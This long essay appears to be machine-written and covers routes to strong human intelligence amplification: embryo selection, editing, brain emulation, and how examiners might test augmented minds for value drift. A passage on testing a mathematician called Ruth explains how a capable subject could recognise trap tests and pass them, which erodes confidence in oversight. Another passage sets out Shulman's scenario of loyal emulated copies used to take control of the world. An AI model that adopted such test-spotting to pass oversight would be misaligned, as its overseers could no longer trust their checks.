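The highest within-family correlation published by 2026 is about 0.45, for a commercial score tested on 4,642 pairs of siblings in Britain and 736 in the United States. It raises the gain from choosing among ten embryos to about 7 points. The makers have not disclosed the score's weights, so outsiders can't check it. The raw correlation was 0.36. The British volunteers took a test of only 13 questions, and their results varied a good deal when they retook it, so the researchers corrected for this noise to estimate how well the score predicts ability itself. Without the correction, the gain would be just under 6 points.

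That correction explains much of an apparent disagreement. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* argues that even an ideal score of this kind could add at most about 6 points with ten embryos, less than the 8 points by which one person's results typically differ between two tests a month apart. That limit is based on test results that haven't been corrected for error, and the uncorrected 2026 figure is just below it.

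Earlier estimates differ mainly in what they assume about *r*. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used a score that explained only 4.3 per cent of the variation in IQ, and found a gain of about 3 points from ten embryos, or 2.5 from the five that a typical IVF cycle yields. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), looking further ahead in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, assumed a spread of 7.5 points and in effect left out *r*, as if the ranking were perfect. Their table, reproduced in *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), came from a simulation of ten million couples and put the gain from ten embryos at 11.5 points. With a spread of 10.6 points, a real score would need a correlation of 0.71 to give the same gain.

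The formula gives these gains in IQ points:

| Embryos | *E*<sub>*n*</sub> | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.45 | Shulman and Bostrom's spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.9 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.3 | 15.5 | 24.3 |

Using a hundred times as many embryos only about doubles the gain. Better scores help more, but their benefit is also limited. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, calculated that selecting among ten embryos would gain 9 points if the score captured everything that the common variants measured at the time could explain.

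Real patients would get a smaller gain, because the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant, and doctors then move on to the next. When *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses in two groups of IVF patients, the gain fell from about 3 points to between 0.4 and 0.7. Scaled up to the 2026 score, that would be between 1 and 2 points.

These figures are averages, and a single child could turn out very differently. For average parents choosing among ten embryos using a genetic score better than any available in 2019, Karavani and colleagues expected the child to have an IQ of about 106, with a 95 per cent range from 88 to 125. The chance of an IQ below 100 would be roughly one in four. They also studied 28 large families with grown children, and in most of them the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest.

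### Choosing again and again before a birth

*How to Make Superbabies*, an essay that favours genetic enhancement, compares choosing embryos to flipping coins and hoping for heads. The comparison also shows how far intelligence could rise above that of the smartest people alive. If 10,000 coins decide the genetic part of someone's IQ, the average person has 5,000 heads, with a standard deviation of 50. If genes account for half the variation in IQ, 50 extra heads add 10.6 points. Raising an average person's IQ by 105 points, to 205, would therefore take about 500 extra heads, for a total of 5,500. The helpful variants that heads represent are all common already, but no one has ever had so many of them at once.

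Testing more embryos from one couple is a poor way to get there, since nearly all of them will have close to the average number of heads for that couple. Breeders get much further by crossing the best offspring, which is like starting the next round with coins weighted slightly towards heads. With human generations this would take centuries. Shulman and Bostrom propose doing it in a laboratory, a process they call iterated embryo selection. Technicians would choose the best embryos, take stem cells from them, turn those into sperm and eggs in six months or less, cross them to make new embryos, and repeat.

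Under Shulman and Bostrom's assumptions, choosing the best of 100 embryos once gains 18.8 points, while choosing the best of ten in each of ten rounds could gain up to 115. With the 2026 score, the figures are 12 and 73. The ten rounds would take about five years. The ten-round totals are upper limits because helpful variants gradually become universal, leaving less variation to select from. The technicians would need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the child would be less closely related to any one couple.

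This version could produce strong amplification. Shulman and Bostrom expected ordinary embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years, but thought lab-made eggs and sperm could make them very large. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as summarised in *SRG 4*, raises the possibility of a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

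In the announcement *New Paper* (2013), MIRI, the institute where Shulman had been a research fellow, wrote that repeated selection might be the only kind of amplification besides brain emulation strong enough to affect the chances of safe AI. MIRI could not say whether it would raise or lower them. Smarter people might be wiser, but they might also speed up ordinary AI research more than safety research, because ordinary AI research is easier to divide among many workers.

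### What parents can buy, and what laboratories can't yet do

Companies already sell embryo scoring. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes two, Genomic Prediction and Herasight, that combine the risks of many diseases into a single ranking. EuroFertile's *Polygenic Embryo Screening (PGT-P)* (2026) reports that Herasight has screened hundreds of embryos for private customers and also sells CogPGT 1.0, a test that predicts an embryo's IQ. EuroFertile adds that every professional body to review the evidence, including the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, considers polygenic screening unready for clinical use.

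American law mostly leaves the decision to clinics and their customers, and an opinion piece in Live Science (2026) called for regulation. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the regulator has approved, which rules out choosing by IQ. The bioethicist Jonathan Anomaly, who works with Herasight, says in the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?* that most parents do not simply pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ.

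Repeated selection depends on making human eggs and sperm from other cells, which EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* identifies as the main technical obstacle. Researchers have made more progress with mice and rats than with people. In September 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported making 82 human eggs by moving the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs and getting them to discard half their chromosomes. About 9 per cent developed for six days after fertilisation, and all of those had abnormal chromosomes. Because the eggs discarded chromosomes more or less at random, they are not usable for even one round of selection. Commercial interest is still strong. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports that Anomaly treats lab-made eggs and sperm as a priority because they would give parents far more embryos to choose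 from.

### Editing needs more knowledge than choosing

If a doctor could use gene editing to turn 500 tails into heads in one embryo, nobody would need to breed anything. *How to Make Superbabies* recommends editing for roughly this reason.

A polygenic score often includes variants that have no effect themselves. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so such a variant can have a positive weight because it usually sits next to one that matters. This is harmless when parents choose an embryo, since they get the whole stretch, but an editor who changes only the variant with no effect gets no benefit. Editing therefore requires researchers to find out which variants cause the effect, so it needs some of the understanding that selection avoided. Each cut can also damage DNA elsewhere, and *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* notes that editing did not scale beyond a few distinct changes at a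 time.

The best-known attempt involved a single gene and still went wrong. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He wanted to copy a natural variant that protects some people against HIV. Millions of healthy people carry that variant, which is about the best natural evidence of safety there could be. But his edits produced new mutations that nobody had studied in people, and these may not be present in every cell. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

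Since 2015, American spending laws have stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering proposals to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, still announced research on embryo editing in 2025. Both said they aimed to prevent inherited disease, which is a much easier target than intelligence because one well-understood gene may be responsible.

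### When the prediction leaves its data behind

Selection may avoid these problems, but its statistical predictions can be less accurate for people who differ from those in the original data. The makers of the commercial score built it using data from people of European ancestry. When they tested it on American children, it kept about 89 per cent of its predictive strength among Hispanic children, 66 per cent among African Americans and 59 per cent among East Asians, although the last figure rests on only 136 children. A likely reason is that a marker and the variant that affects the trait aren't inherited together equally often in every population. Researchers could correct for this if they knew the causes, but with only correlations they have to collect new data.

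Repeated selection would create the same problem, because every round reshuffles the DNA and separates some markers from the variants they stood for. The weights also assume that effects simply add up, so that a helpful variant is worth as much to someone with 5,500 heads as to someone with 5,000. That seems roughly true among ordinary people, but nobody has data on people with 5,500 heads. Chicken breeders have made their birds far larger than the wild ancestor by accumulating small natural differences, so adding up effects can keep working well beyond the natural range. But the fastest-growing birds often have bad legs and weak hearts.

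Chicken breeders measured each generation as adults before choosing the next, so they could have stopped when the birds began to limp. Repeated selection in a dish is fast because no generation has to grow up before the next is chosen. So if the weights stop working in the fourth round, the technicians will carry on for six more, and nobody will find out until a child has grown up.

One reply is to select only within the range of scores the data cover. In a survey of half a million people, the highest polygenic score should be about 4.6 standard deviations above average. With a within-family correlation of 0.45, each standard deviation of score corresponds to about 6.75 IQ points, so that person's predicted advantage is about 31 points. Average parents could have a child close to that limit after four rounds of choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos. The child's expected IQ would be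 about 130, and some such children would by luck turn out much higher, but this falls far short of strong amplification.

To go further without guessing, people would have to raise those children, measure them as adults, and recalculate the weights before continuing. At about 7 points per human generation, a gain of 105 points would take more than 14 generations, or about 360 years. Four laboratory rounds between births would shorten this to four generations, or about a century, which is still much longer than forecasts for AI. Natural variation therefore provides a safe first step, and perhaps a fairly large one, but later steps are slow because each prediction depends on a population that the previous step has to create.

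### Harms that nobody has thought to measure

Most variants affect more than one trait, so parents who choose for intelligence are also choosing other traits. So far the known side effects look mostly welcome. The makers of the commercial score compared it with 20 psychological traits in more than 5,000 American children. Children with higher scores had fewer symptoms of attention disorders and fewer psychotic-like experiences. Autistic traits, which people had worried about, were if anything slightly less common in these children.

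A large study of ordinary children can miss an effect that becomes important when the gains are larger. Suppose each standard deviation of the score moves someone 0.02 standard deviations closer to a mental illness. A study of that size could easily miss this, and it would hardly matter to parents choosing once. But a gain of ten standard deviations would produce a shift of 0.2. On a bell curve, an illness that affects 2 per cent of people would then affect about 3.2 per cent. That might be an acceptable risk for an extra 67 IQ points, but the parents would not have known about it when they chose.

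Screening for disease at the same time offers some protection, because parents can reject an embryo that has a high score for IQ but also a high risk of schizophrenia. *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, 2021) found that rejecting only the embryos at highest risk achieves little, while picking the one at lowest risk can reduce the relative risk substantially, by close to half with some risk scores.

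*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* warns that such percentages can overstate the method's benefit. If doctors define severe obesity as a body mass index above 40, an embryo choice that lowers someone's index from 41 to 40 counts as preventing a case, though the person's health has barely changed. Preventing a case means more for a disease like cancer, which a person either has or doesn't have.

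Disease scores also have to work within families, and *Development and validation of polygenic scores for within-family prediction of disease risks* reports that very few had passed that test before it examined 17 scores. More importantly, parents can screen only against harms that researchers have already named and measured in large numbers of people. Scores exist for diabetes and depression, but there is no established score for noticing that a plan is failing or for the careless searching that stimulants caused in the knapsack trial. Gradual value drift would be even harder to measure with a survey.

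Some of these harms will become apparent, but slowly. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* says the first baby to follow polygenic screening was born in mid-2020, so the oldest such child is now six. *Foretelling the Future*, a review of embryo testing, says most of the evidence comes from modelling rather than clinical outcomes. The commercial score showed no link with Alzheimer's disease among siblings, but most of them are too young to have developed it.

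The child has no say in any of this, though no child chooses its genes. When parents pick one embryo in ten, they could have had the same child by chance, and picking another embryo would have meant having a different child. It is hard to see how their choice wrongs the child if it creates no unusual danger. But an edited embryo could have grown up unedited, so a mistake in editing leaves a particular person worse off. Repeated selection also exposes the child to risks that ordinary conception doesn't, because it produces a combination of genes far outside any that parents have produced by chance.

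### Pearce's self-editing adults

The philosopher David Pearce proposed that adults edit their own genes, which would avoid both the long wait and the problem of consent. *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) predicts that "biohackers" will do this in a feedback loop, with each round making them better able to plan the next. Changing embryos, by contrast, would bring gains over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. Pearce expected adults to begin with single genes and work up to hundreds, using software that hides most of the complexity, much as people now use computers without writing machine code.

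Researchers gave mice extra copies of a gene for NR2B, part of a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned faster, but they also seemed to feel more pain. Pearce imagines a biohacker making the same change and then adding a variant of the gene SCN9A to dull the pain. That variant may need a correction of its own, and he concedes that the things to consider "soon snowball". The biohacker is assembling a combination of genes that nobody has tried, whereas an embryo chosen from ten has one that chance might have produced in any family. The untried combination involves the same sort of interactions that make a cocktail of 34 drugs untestable.

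Pearce doubted that formal trials would solve this. They would take decades because humans live so long, and he thought well-controlled trials might be impossible because everyone except an identical twin is genetically unique. The second objection is too strong, since drug trials also enrol genetically unique people and random assignment balances their differences on average. But the delay is a serious problem for his feedback loop, because a cleverer biohacker may design the next edit in an afternoon but will still have to wait years to learn whether the last one was a mistake.

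He accepted that accidents and personal tragedies would probably happen, but he thought leaving human nature as it is would be more dangerous, because people who evolved to fight one another now have weapons of mass destruction. He also pointed out that every ordinary conception is an unregulated genetic experiment. That comparison is fair for parents who choose among their own embryos, but people have seen how billions of ordinary conceptions turn out and would have no such experience with a brain that has a hundred new edits.

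Pearce wanted biohackers to try their edits in computer simulations first, so that they wouldn't have to learn everything from accidents. A polygenic score can't serve as such a simulation, because it contains only averages from people who were never edited. The simulation would have to show how the altered genes change a working brain, and how that brain then thinks. Anyone able to build it would already have most of what the understanding premise requires, unless they could copy a working brain into the computer.

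## Copying a brain before understanding it

Whole brain emulation, or uploading, would give Pearce's biohackers their simulation without anyone having to work out how a brain thinks. Engineers would record the parts of a particular brain and the connections between them, program a computer with the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, and run the program. Similarly, a clockmaker's apprentice who measures every gear correctly can build a copy that keeps time, even if he knows nothing about the physics of pendulums.

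The copy has to work for the same reasons as the original. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates this with a language model that has learned to imitate a person's writing from their diary. If a friend asks about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, the model will probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none. An experimenter could also alter an emulation to find out what the same change would do to the diarist, which altering the language model wouldn't show.

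### Scanning, translation and simulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), written after a workshop in Oxford, divides copying a brain into three stages. In the first, a laboratory preserves the brain chemically, cuts it into very thin slices and photographs them under a microscope. Most workshop participants thought that each point in the images should cover 5 by 5 nanometres of a slice 50 nanometres thick. A cubic millimetre contains 800 trillion such points, and a human brain takes up more than a million cubic millimetres. Scanning this way destroys the brain, so the person must already be dead or willing to die.

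In the translation stage, software traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses where it connects to others, and estimates the strength of each connection. In the last stage, simulation, a computer updates the state of every part thousands of times a second and also simulates a body and some surroundings.

Sandberg and Bostrom saw "little need for whole-system understanding" in copying a brain. If thinking depends on rhythms that arise when many neurons fire together, an accurate model of the neurons will produce those rhythms, whether or not the engineers know about them. But the engineers still need to understand the neurons, and they need some idea of what the brain does to collect the right data and test the result. Copying a brain therefore mainly requires understanding cells, which is easier than understanding a mind because researchers can study cells one at a time in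 a dish.

They also have to know how much detail they can leave out. Someone who emulates an old computer can copy what happens to its bits and ignore the electric currents in its chips, because small variations in the currents don't affect the bits. Turbulent water has no such cut-off, since the smallest eddies can alter the largest. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that emulation may be infeasible if brains have no cut-off either. Most of the workshop guessed that the cut-off lay somewhere in the middle three rows of this table, which gives their estimates for a human brain running at normal speed.

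| What the program models | Operations per second | Earliest year on a $1 million computer |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10<sup>15</sup> | 2008 to 2023 |
| Individual neurons and when they fire | 10<sup>18</sup> | 2019 to 2042 |
| Electrical state of small compartments within neurons | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2033 to 2068 |
| Chemical concentrations in those compartments | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2044 to 2087 |
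| Individual molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> | 2111 to 2201 |

The figure of 10<sup>22</sup>, for example, comes from 10<sup>15</sup> compartments that each need 1,000 operations, 10,000 times a second. The earlier date in each row assumes that computing gets cheaper as fast as it had for supercomputers, and the later date uses the slower trend for ordinary computers. The slower trend has been more accurate so far. Under that trend, a billion dollars would buy 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second by about 2023, and the American supercomputer Frontier, which cost roughly $600 million, reached that speed in 2022.

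### Yudkowsky's computing-power objection

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky argued that emulating a brain wastes computing power. A faithful copy has to reproduce every biological quirk that affects how the brain processes information, so it needs far more useful computing power than the brain has. Anyone who can run an emulation could already run an equally capable AI with a more efficient design.

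If intelligence depends only on the average activity of groups of neurons, engineers who don't know this and model every compartment of each neuron to be safe will need ten million times as much computing power as necessary. By Sandberg and Bostrom's dates, AI developers who knew the efficient design could afford to run it 25 to 45 years before they could afford to run the detailed model.

But developers would still have to find that design, whereas a brain scan provides a program that nobody had to write. An emulation could also run slowly at first. In the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, the economist James Miller suggested that the first one might need ten seconds for each second of human thought, which would cut the computing power required by a factor of ten. So emulation could still arrive before AI, even though the hardware for AI would probably come first.

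Yudkowsky had other reasons for expecting AI first. He thought that before anyone could scan a whole brain, researchers would have learned a lot about how it works from years of studying detailed pictures of its circuits. He also thought scanning would probably require molecular nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom and might put more computing power on a desk than all human brains combined. He acknowledged that better microscopes might be enough, and researchers have since mapped entire fly brains with electron microscopes.

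He seems to have been right about the order, though AI developers got ahead by training larger networks, not by learning the brain's design. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* considers the worry that a flying machine with struts for bones and motors for muscles might leave out something essential, such as the way air passes between feathers. Aircraft fly without feathers. A brain emulation can leave out less, because it must behave like one particular brain.

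### A fly that cannot remember

Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, while the most complete brain model anyone has put in a simulated body is a fly's. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems showed the simulated fly walking, grooming and drinking. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the model has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each model neuron adds up incoming signals, gradually loses the charge, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. According to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, an earlier version without a body correctly predicted which neurons respond to tastes and start the fly feeding.

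However, Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that the connections in Eon's model never change, so the fly can't form a memory. Sandberg and Bostrom's test for an emulated insect or snail requires it to learn, so Eon's fly fails. They also suggested training the animal before scanning it, then checking whether the copy still responds as trained. A human copy with the same limitation would be little use as a researcher, because it couldn't learn from its own experiments.

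A larger map, released in September 2026, covers the whole central nervous system of a male fruit fly, about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). Programmers soon posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how these worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations for which he could find the code had no complete loop from sensation to movement. In one, the fly was supposed to hit blocks in time to music, but it made little use of what it saw and could play only one track.

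A wiring diagram is not enough to copy a brain, because two neurons with the same connections can respond differently. Biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, in 1986. Forty years later, models based on it reproduce some of the worm's behaviours, but nobody has a complete emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method can yet record every firing of more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once. They expect that researchers will be able to map larger brains than they can record, and so will have to infer what many cells do from their structure and chemistry. Nobody knows how to do that reliably, so copying a brain still requires a better understanding of its cells.

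The best mammalian brain map with recordings of neural activity covers about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The MICrONS project published it in 2025, with roughly half a billion synapses and recordings from about 75,000 of the neurons. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times as large. Eon hopes to emulate one within two years, which looks very optimistic. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging alone would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Paying people to check the tracing would add $7 billion to $21 billion.

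Software could greatly reduce the cost of checking. Faster microscopes and AI tracing have already cut the cost of mapping a neuron from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping the 100 billion neurons in a human brain (Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate) would cost $10 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total to $100 billion.

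A human brain has about 800,000 times as many neurons as Eon's model. It has about 20 million times as many synapses, based on Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>15</sup> connections.

### Whether copied workers would speed up research suddenly

Emulation is still far off, but the aftermath of the first success matters for the bootstrapping problem because the copies could help improve emulation. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this with Miller and Carl Shulman in November 2008. Hanson expected dozens of groups to try once a billion dollars bought a 1 per cent chance of success. He thought the winner's first emulation would be very expensive to run, and that the winner would then look for ways to make it cheaper while checking that it stayed sane. He could not see how the leading project could be much more than a year ahead, because there were few plausible approaches and information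 would leak. He expected the economy to grow much faster, but did not expect anyone to take over the world.

Shulman thought the decisive moment would come when running a copied engineer cost less than hiring a human one. From then on, the project could have as many engineers as its computers could run. He let *s* be the researcher-years spent on the design so far, *h* the amount of hardware, and *e* the number of researchers that each unit of hardware can run, which rises as the design improves. The project then adds researcher-years at the rate

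d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*).

Suppose 2,000 people took five years to produce the first cheap emulation, which is 10,000 researcher-years. A million copies at normal speed would double that in under four days. If doubling *s* also doubles *e*, every later doubling takes the same time. If doubling *s* raises *e* by only 10 per cent, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the tenth takes more than two years. Shulman expected a large increase in hardware to cause an explosion. Ten times the hardware would make every doubling ten times faster, but it wouldn't prevent the slowdown in the second case.

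Hanson replied that a company that is good at making emulations isn't necessarily good at making them cheaper. A company that uses its own copies for research also gives up the rent others would have paid, so the copies are not cheap labour. Yudkowsky answered that whoever had the cheapest copies would get the cheapest research, and that this advantage would compound. Hanson's point is a good reason to doubt that one company would keep everything for itself, but a weaker reason to doubt a sudden speed-up, because a company that rents a million copies can also put them to work on research.

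How sudden the change would be also depends on which obstacle is overcome last. If it is computing power, the first emulation will need one of the largest computers in the world, and there won't be enough hardware to run a million more. If it is scanning or the study of neurons, enough hardware for many copies may already exist. Zanichelli and colleagues consider a lack of data the more fundamental limit at present, although memory and the links between processors would also constrain models of mammal brains. That makes Shulman's scenario somewhat more plausible than it would be if hardware were the main problem.

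### Brain-like AI from an unfinished copy

Hanson expected engineers to make the first emulation cheaper by "several orders of magnitude". Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could do this without understanding the brain well enough to write an AI from scratch. He added that a technology able to make an uploaded mind a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane could also make it smarter. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably contain far more detail than it needed. For example, modeling whole neurons instead of their compartments would cut the computing required by a factor of 10,000 in Sandberg and Bostrom's table. Engineers could test whether the simplified copy still behaved normally without learning much about how it thinks.

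Yudkowsky's concern is harder to answer for the years before the first emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* separates scanning a particular brain from working out the rules by which neurons compute and change. A scan is useless without these rules, which might be useful on their own. A company that worked out how the cortex learns could build a large artificial cortex and train it on any data it chose. Sandberg and Bostrom expected partial results to be useful in AI, and their roadmap includes models of the retina and of circuits in the visual cortex long before a model of a human brain.

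Such an AI might think like a brain without having any particular person's memories or affections, which are the main reason to trust a copy. People who fund emulation in the hope of a trustworthy mind could therefore help someone else build an untrustworthy one first. They could reduce this danger by funding scanning before research into the rules, but a large collection of scans would also help researchers work out the rules.

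### Backups, and experiments on people who may suffer

A faithful copy of an average person is no smarter than the original. It can be duplicated and run faster, but Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would ever produce a human insight. Strong amplification would still require changing the copy. Researchers could predict the effects of those changes no better than they can for a living brain, but they could test them much more thoroughly.

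An engineer could save the copy's state, alter one version and compare it with an unaltered one. Ordinary trials need many volunteers partly because people differ, but these two versions would start out identical. Testing the 561 pairs of drugs, which would have taken more than 67,000 volunteers, would need only computing time if the emulation were detailed enough to respond to drugs. A twenty-year follow-up, which might be long enough to reveal slow value drift, would take about ten weeks at 100 times normal speed. The engineer could also make a change gradually, stop at the first sign of trouble and restore the backup. No other route to strong amplification offers reversible steps of this kind.

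Shulman described how a government might use these methods to keep millions of copies loyal while it took control of the world. It would scan people it trusted, test copies "to destruction", and regularly return the rest to saved states. Earlier versions would check whether learning had changed the later ones' values. Methods that defend well against value drift could therefore also work well for running a dictatorship. Hanson pointed out that even twins fight, and doubted that the copies would stay so united.

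Copies of one person also share that person's faults. Yudkowsky worried about smart people who seemed nice at first "all slowly going insane in the same way". If the scanning method slightly mismeasures some type of synapse, every copy will have the same error, and comparing them with one another won't reveal it. The project would need to copy several people and compare each copy with records of the original person and accounts from friends.

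These trials may also seriously harm the copies. If an emulation has experiences, a failed experiment could leave it terrified or in pain, and running it a thousand times faster could make it endure months of that in an afternoon. Yudkowsky said that Hanson's cost-cutting would involve torture and murder. Hanson did not think it obviously unethical to experiment on a willing emulated volunteer, or on oneself. But the person who consents before the scan is not the copy that wakes up in the experiment, and the copy may no longer agree once it learns that it is the copy. It can't leave the trial, because the experimenters control the computer it runs on. Starting with mice would spare people, but an emulated mouse might suffer too.

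Backups don't entirely solve this problem. If an altered copy has lived for a year since the last save, restoring the backup erases everything it experienced and became in that year. The copy may object that it understands more than its earlier self and likes what it has become. The experimenters would then have to decide whether the change was an improvement or value drift.

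## Whether ordinary people can judge an augmented mind

On every route to augmentation, someone eventually has to decide whether the result is good enough to continue. People using small steps, selection or copying can go ahead without predicting everything a change will do, because they expect to notice afterwards if it has gone wrong.

Checking is often much easier than predicting. A diner can tell that soup is too salty without knowing how to cook. Checking a clever person is harder, because she can work out what her examiners hope to find and change her behaviour to suit them. How much this matters depends on whether they are checking her ability, her sanity or her values.

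### Ability, sanity and values

Suppose a team augments a mathematician called Ruth. Her ability is fairly easy to check, even if IQ tests are unreliable at her level, because many hard problems have answers that are easy to confirm. If she says she has proved a theorem, a computer can verify each step. If she says she can predict which of fifty compounds will kill a bacterium, a laboratory can try them. She can't pass these tests by pretending, though they may understate her ability because she could fail on purpose. They also don't cover questions such as whether a treaty will hold for thirty years.

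Sanity is harder to check. Psychiatrists can watch for several years whether Ruth sleeps, keeps her friends and admits mistakes, and few people could hide a serious breakdown for that long. The difficulty is telling whether a strange belief is a delusion or a discovery. If Ruth believes that a colleague is poisoning her tea, a chemist can test it, but if she believes that most of economics rests on a single error, the examiners may need years to find out whether she is right.

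The examiners also want to know whether Ruth would put other people's safety before her reputation. They ask what she would do if she found a dangerous fault in the drug that had made her famous, and she says she would withdraw it at once. Someone who cared only about their own reputation would say the same, because the answer the examiners want is obvious. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, John Harris (2010) distinguishes ethical expertise, which is knowing what is good, from "being better at being good". An interview tests ethical expertise, which augmentation may well improve.

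So the examiners test Ruth's behaviour. They give her data with a hidden flaw, let her think nobody else will look at it, and see whether she reports the flaw at some cost to herself. Suppose they start with a 10 per cent suspicion that the augmentation has made her selfish, that an unselfish person always passes, and that a selfish person of ordinary ability passes half the time. After five passes, the chance that she is selfish falls to about 0.3 per cent. But if a selfish Ruth would recognise, and therefore pass, 95 per cent of the traps, five passes only reduce the chance to about 8 per cent. The examiners would need 68 passes to be as confident as before, which would also give her a lot of practice at recognising traps.

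So the better the augmentation has worked, the less a pass proves. But Ruth lived for decades before the operation, when she was no better than anyone else at spotting a test, so the examiners only have to find out whether her values have changed, rather than work them out from nothing.

### Drift, or a change of mind

Ruth may behave differently after the operation without any value drift. If she stops giving to a charity because she learns it is fraudulent, she has corrected a belief and still cares about the same things. If she visits a slaughterhouse and begins to care about animals, her values have changed, but this isn't drift, because the visit could have changed them before the operation too. It is drift if the operation itself made her care more or less about something. Drift is defined by its cause, so it may be harmless or even an improvement.

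Growing wiser can also change what someone cares about, but this happens because she has learned something or found a mistake in her thinking, by standards she already accepted.

Suppose Ruth used to put her brother's welfare far ahead of any stranger's, but after the operation she counts them equally. She explains that people favour their relatives because ancestors who did so left more descendants, which would have happened whether or not relatives really matter more. The feeling that they matter more is therefore no evidence that they do. Philosophers call this an evolutionary debunking argument. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that such arguments support drastic revisions to human values. They are writing about AI, but a very clever person could use the same arguments.

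Ruth may have seen through a prejudice, or the operation may have dulled her affection for her brother so that she no longer resisted a weak argument. She would give the same explanation in both cases, and she might not know which was true.

Researchers could investigate by giving some volunteers a reversible version of the treatment and others a placebo, and having half of each group read the argument. If treated people who haven't read it grow colder towards their families than untreated people do, the treatment is causing drift. If the argument persuades treated and untreated readers equally, the treatment isn't responsible. But if only treated readers change, the treatment may have helped them understand a good argument, or it may have removed the feeling that protects other people from a bad one. We would expect the same result from an augmentation that works, since its purpose is to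 let people follow reasoning that others can't.

Even knowing the full cause of the change would not settle whether it was welcome. Harris mentions weaker family ties as a possible unwanted effect of biological moral enhancement (using drugs, genes or other biological methods to make people behave better). Persson and Savulescu reply in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) that stronger altruism and a stronger sense of justice would weaken those ties only where they lead to things like nepotism, and that nobody should object to that.

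### How far a human brain guarantees human values

Yudkowsky and Soares think examiners can rely on more than tests, because an augmented person keeps the ordinary human brain architecture. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they write that humans come "pre-aligned", and that the smartest people have the same basic concern for others as everyone else. Augmented researchers would only need to become clever enough to work out how to build a safe AI, so they would not have to stay sane while their minds grew millions of times larger. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such people to be better than we are at noticing their own rationalising. They accept that worrying about a power grab is reasonable.

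The argument is convincing for a gain of 10 points. Siblings differ by about 12 IQ points on average, assuming the standard deviation of 10.6 points from the embryo calculations, and people don't think the smarter one needs special supervision. The method still matters, because a drug could add 10 points by changing the brain in a way unlike any difference between siblings.

Whether a gain of 50 IQ points produces a mind with existing examples depends on where the person starts. More than three million living people have reached 150, the result of a gain from 100, but the bell curve predicts nobody at 200, the result of a gain from 150. Yudkowsky and Soares want people somewhat beyond Einstein, so their proposal goes just past the level for which there are examples.

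"The same architecture" is a weaker assurance beyond the human range. *Downside risks of genomic selection* (TsviBT, 2022) gives the example of Robert Wadlow, who was almost nine feet tall, had circulation problems and died at 22. His body had the usual human plan but could not cope with being about 15 standard deviations above average height. TsviBT suggests that any fifty genetic variants for height might be harmless together while a thousand would not be. The comparison isn't exact, because a hormonal abnormality caused Wadlow's growth. It is also less alarming at the seven standard deviations that TsviBT recommends for intelligence. For height, that would be about 220 centimetres, which several professional basketball players have reached.

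We can learn little about values from bodies that still function at seven standard deviations, though. TsviBT raises the possibility that people are kind only while they depend on one another and would otherwise be cruel. If so, Ruth might treat people worse once she no longer needed their help or feared their disapproval, even if her brain were as human as before. This is a serious objection to relying on similar brains, because absolute rulers have had ordinary human brains too. Vinge's fear of a "sinister elite" was also about normal human motives in unusually powerful people.

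The danger of value drift also depends on the method of amplification, and *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* rates it highest for brain emulation. Structures deep in the brain play a large part in what people care about, and their cells are more varied than those of the cortex, so they would be harder to model accurately. Engineers might fill gaps in the model with whatever seemed to work. The emulation could then reason very much like the original person but care about different things.

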